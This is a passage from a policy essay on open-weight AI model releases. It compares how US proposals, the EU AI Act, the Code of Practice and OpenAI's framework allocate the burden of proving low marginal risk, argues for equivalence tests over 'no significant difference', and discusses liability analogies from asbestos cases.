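The government has sometimes restricted access first and left the company to seek permission. In June it required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, both closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The developer of an open model could not have cut off access after publishing the weights.

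Congress is considering bills that would change who bears the burden of proof. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, so the model would stay off the market while the regulator was undecided. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet official safety standards, and let the commerce secretary block an unacceptably dangerous model. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. If a regulator can only block releases, a model whose danger remains uncertain will usually be released.

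### What Europe lets a developer compare

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which subjects its developer to extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must substantiate the argument. An open-weight model is not exempt from these duties if it poses systemic risk.

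The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs it must set beforehand what level of risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed only if the model meets that standard. Uncertainty therefore counts against release, although the developer makes the first judgement.

The Code allows two comparisons with other models. The more generous one is in Commitment 6, which requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft unless the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal such a model. Like Calel and colleagues' search for an inferior wind farm, this condition requires someone to identify an actual alternative that is better.

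Under the other comparison, a developer may do less testing, and may skip outside evaluation, if a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have either been through the Code's full risk assessment or come out before the Code did. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error, and must not introduce materially different dangers.

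This differs from the usual claim of low marginal risk because the reference must be safe, not just available. A developer could not use it to argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because a rival has published an equally dangerous one.

### What OpenAI must "rigorously confirm"

OpenAI's clause on competitors requires it to "rigorously confirm" only the facts about the other developer's model and safeguards. For the claim about marginal risk, OpenAI has only to "assess" that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

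Even those facts are hard to confirm when the competitor's model is closed, because its published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. None of the six frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined explains how the company would overcome these problems.

An open-weight model is much easier to check, since OpenAI could download it, test it and see how quickly fine-tuning removes its refusals. An open release is therefore the event most likely to satisfy the clause. OpenAI could use another developer's release as proof that it may relax its own requirements, and would itself judge whether that proof was good enough.

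### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Developers often support a claim of low marginal risk by reporting that a new model did not score significantly higher than an existing one. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large. If a test finds no significant difference, the models may be equally dangerous, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart.

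Imagine a trial in which 80 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Forty use the best open model already available, and eight of them succeed. Forty use the new model, and twelve succeed. The success rates are 20% and 30%, and the uncertainty in the difference is:

*standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points*

The 95% range is the difference plus or minus about twice the standard error. The new model might therefore do anything from lowering the success rate by 9 points to raising it by 29. Since the range includes zero, the developer can truthfully report no significant difference, even though the best guess is that the model made success 50% more likely.

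An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. Before the trial, the assessor fixes a margin, the largest increase that would be tolerable, and then assumes that the new model exceeds it until the data show otherwise. A full equivalence test also checks whether the new model is much worse, but nobody minds if it helps attackers less, so the assessor needs only the upper limit:

*difference + 1.645 × standard error < margin*

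With 1.645, a model whose true increase equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. If the margin is 5 points, the claim fails in the small trial, because the result is 10 + 16 = 26 points. A second trial might have 1,000 people in each group, of whom 200 succeed with the old model and 210 with the new one. The result is then 1 + 3 = 4 points, which is below the margin, so the claim passes.

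The table shows roughly how often each rule would clear a risky model, which raises the true success rate from 20% to 30%, and a harmless one, which leaves it at 20%. The margin is again 5 points.

| People in each group | Risky model shows no significant difference | Risky model passes the equivalence test | Harmless model passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 1–2% | 14% |
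| 100 | 62% | Under 1% | 22% |
| 300 | 19% | About 0.1% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Almost never | 87% |

Under the usual rule, a developer with a risky model does best by running a small trial. The equivalence rule gives developers a reason to collect more data, because even a harmless model would probably fail in a small trial.

The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect on the core procedure but could not rule out a large one across the tasks. Similarly, OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss scored "within noise" of its rivals on one biology test doesn't establish that the models were equal, because the noise may have been large enough to hide a difference that would matter.

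Equivalence tests are routine in medicine. To sell a generic drug in the United States, a manufacturer generally has to show that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' absorption must fall between 80% and 125%, so the manufacturer can't get approval by testing too few people to detect a difference.

Choosing a margin would be harder for AI, because a five-point difference on a laboratory task might lead to almost no deaths or to many, depending on how many people would attempt an attack. A developer who sets the margin after seeing the results can make nearly any model pass. Small margins also add up over many releases if each model is compared only with the last one. Drug researchers have long known about this problem, which arises when they test a new drug against one that was itself slightly worse than its predecessor.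 The comparison should therefore also include a fixed older model.

Few developers could run a laboratory trial with 2,000 volunteers. They might instead have the models attempt a task thousands of times, but repeating the same few questions gives little evidence of how the models would do on other questions.

### Who should carry the burden

The first argument for putting the burden of proof on the AI developer is that it has information others lack. It knows what went into the training data, can test versions of the model that never refuse, and has the model for months before anyone else. Ruan and colleagues describe a similar problem with carbon offsets, where a project developer has reason to show investors a high return and regulators a low one. If missing evidence helped the AI developer's case, the developer would benefit from not running the most revealing tests.

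The other main reason is that a release cannot be reversed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone misuses it. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and standard tests may miss the change.

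There is also a serious case for making those who want restrictions prove harm. A ban does harm from the first day, while the danger it addresses may be speculative. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing benefits such as lower AI costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members presumably benefit from cheap models, but so do hospitals and universities. Özcan and colleagues, who favour stricter rules, cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national GDP worldwide, but they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for open AI models.

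Developers also object that they can't prove a negative. No number of tests can show that no attacker will ever find a use for a model, so a regulator who demands that proof is in effect banning open releases. An equivalence test resolves much of this objection, because evidence can support a claim such as "no more than 5 points better on these tasks than the best existing open model." It doesn't resolve the complaint that only large companies could afford to produce the evidence, since a requirement that OpenAI could meet in a few weeks might end open releases from a university.

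US courts have long distrusted permits for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, and that a court had to rule promptly. If judges treated model weights the same way, Congress might be unable to make the developer prove its case, even if the risks justified doing so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

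Who should have to prove their case depends on the model. If a small model is well below others already available for download, the government should have to explain why it wants to interfere, much as a positive list spares a carbon offset project from individual proof. If a release may be better than any other open model at making weapons or breaking into networks, the developer should have to prove its claim, because it has the better evidence and could not undo a mistake. An outside body would need to update the cutoff between these cases often, or the cutoff would go out of date, as the Clean Development Mechanism's positive list did for solar power.

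### When nobody alone made the difference

A developer might prove that its release made no difference to a particular harm. Williams and colleagues argue that this might not settle who is responsible, using the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines. None of the mines provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because exposure at the other four was more than enough.

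Every mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although together they caused the death. A court that asked only whether the harm would have happened anyway would find none of the five liable. Some courts instead hold each mine liable for failing to protect the worker. Britain's highest court faced a related problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where workers could not show which employer's asbestos had made them ill. The judges held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each negligent employer liable. They relaxed the usual burden of proof because it would have left people who were undoubtedly injured with nobody to sue.

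The same could happen when several open models give an attacker similar help. Williams and colleagues suggest sexual images made without consent as an example, where more than one model might contribute to a single person's injury. They add that a company would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable if it had recognised the danger and adopted a safeguard, then dropped it because a competitor had none.

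The comparison has limits. The mine operators exposed the worker directly, whereas a criminal has to choose to misuse a model, and courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate crime. The operators were also all careless, but it is not careless to release a model that tests show to be harmless. A victim may also never learn which models an attacker used.

Liability also comes too late for the worst harms. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a court might have no power over a foreign developer. The threat of a lawsuit could still make developers more careful about frequent, traceable abuses. But for catastrophes, the burden of proof matters most before the weights are public.
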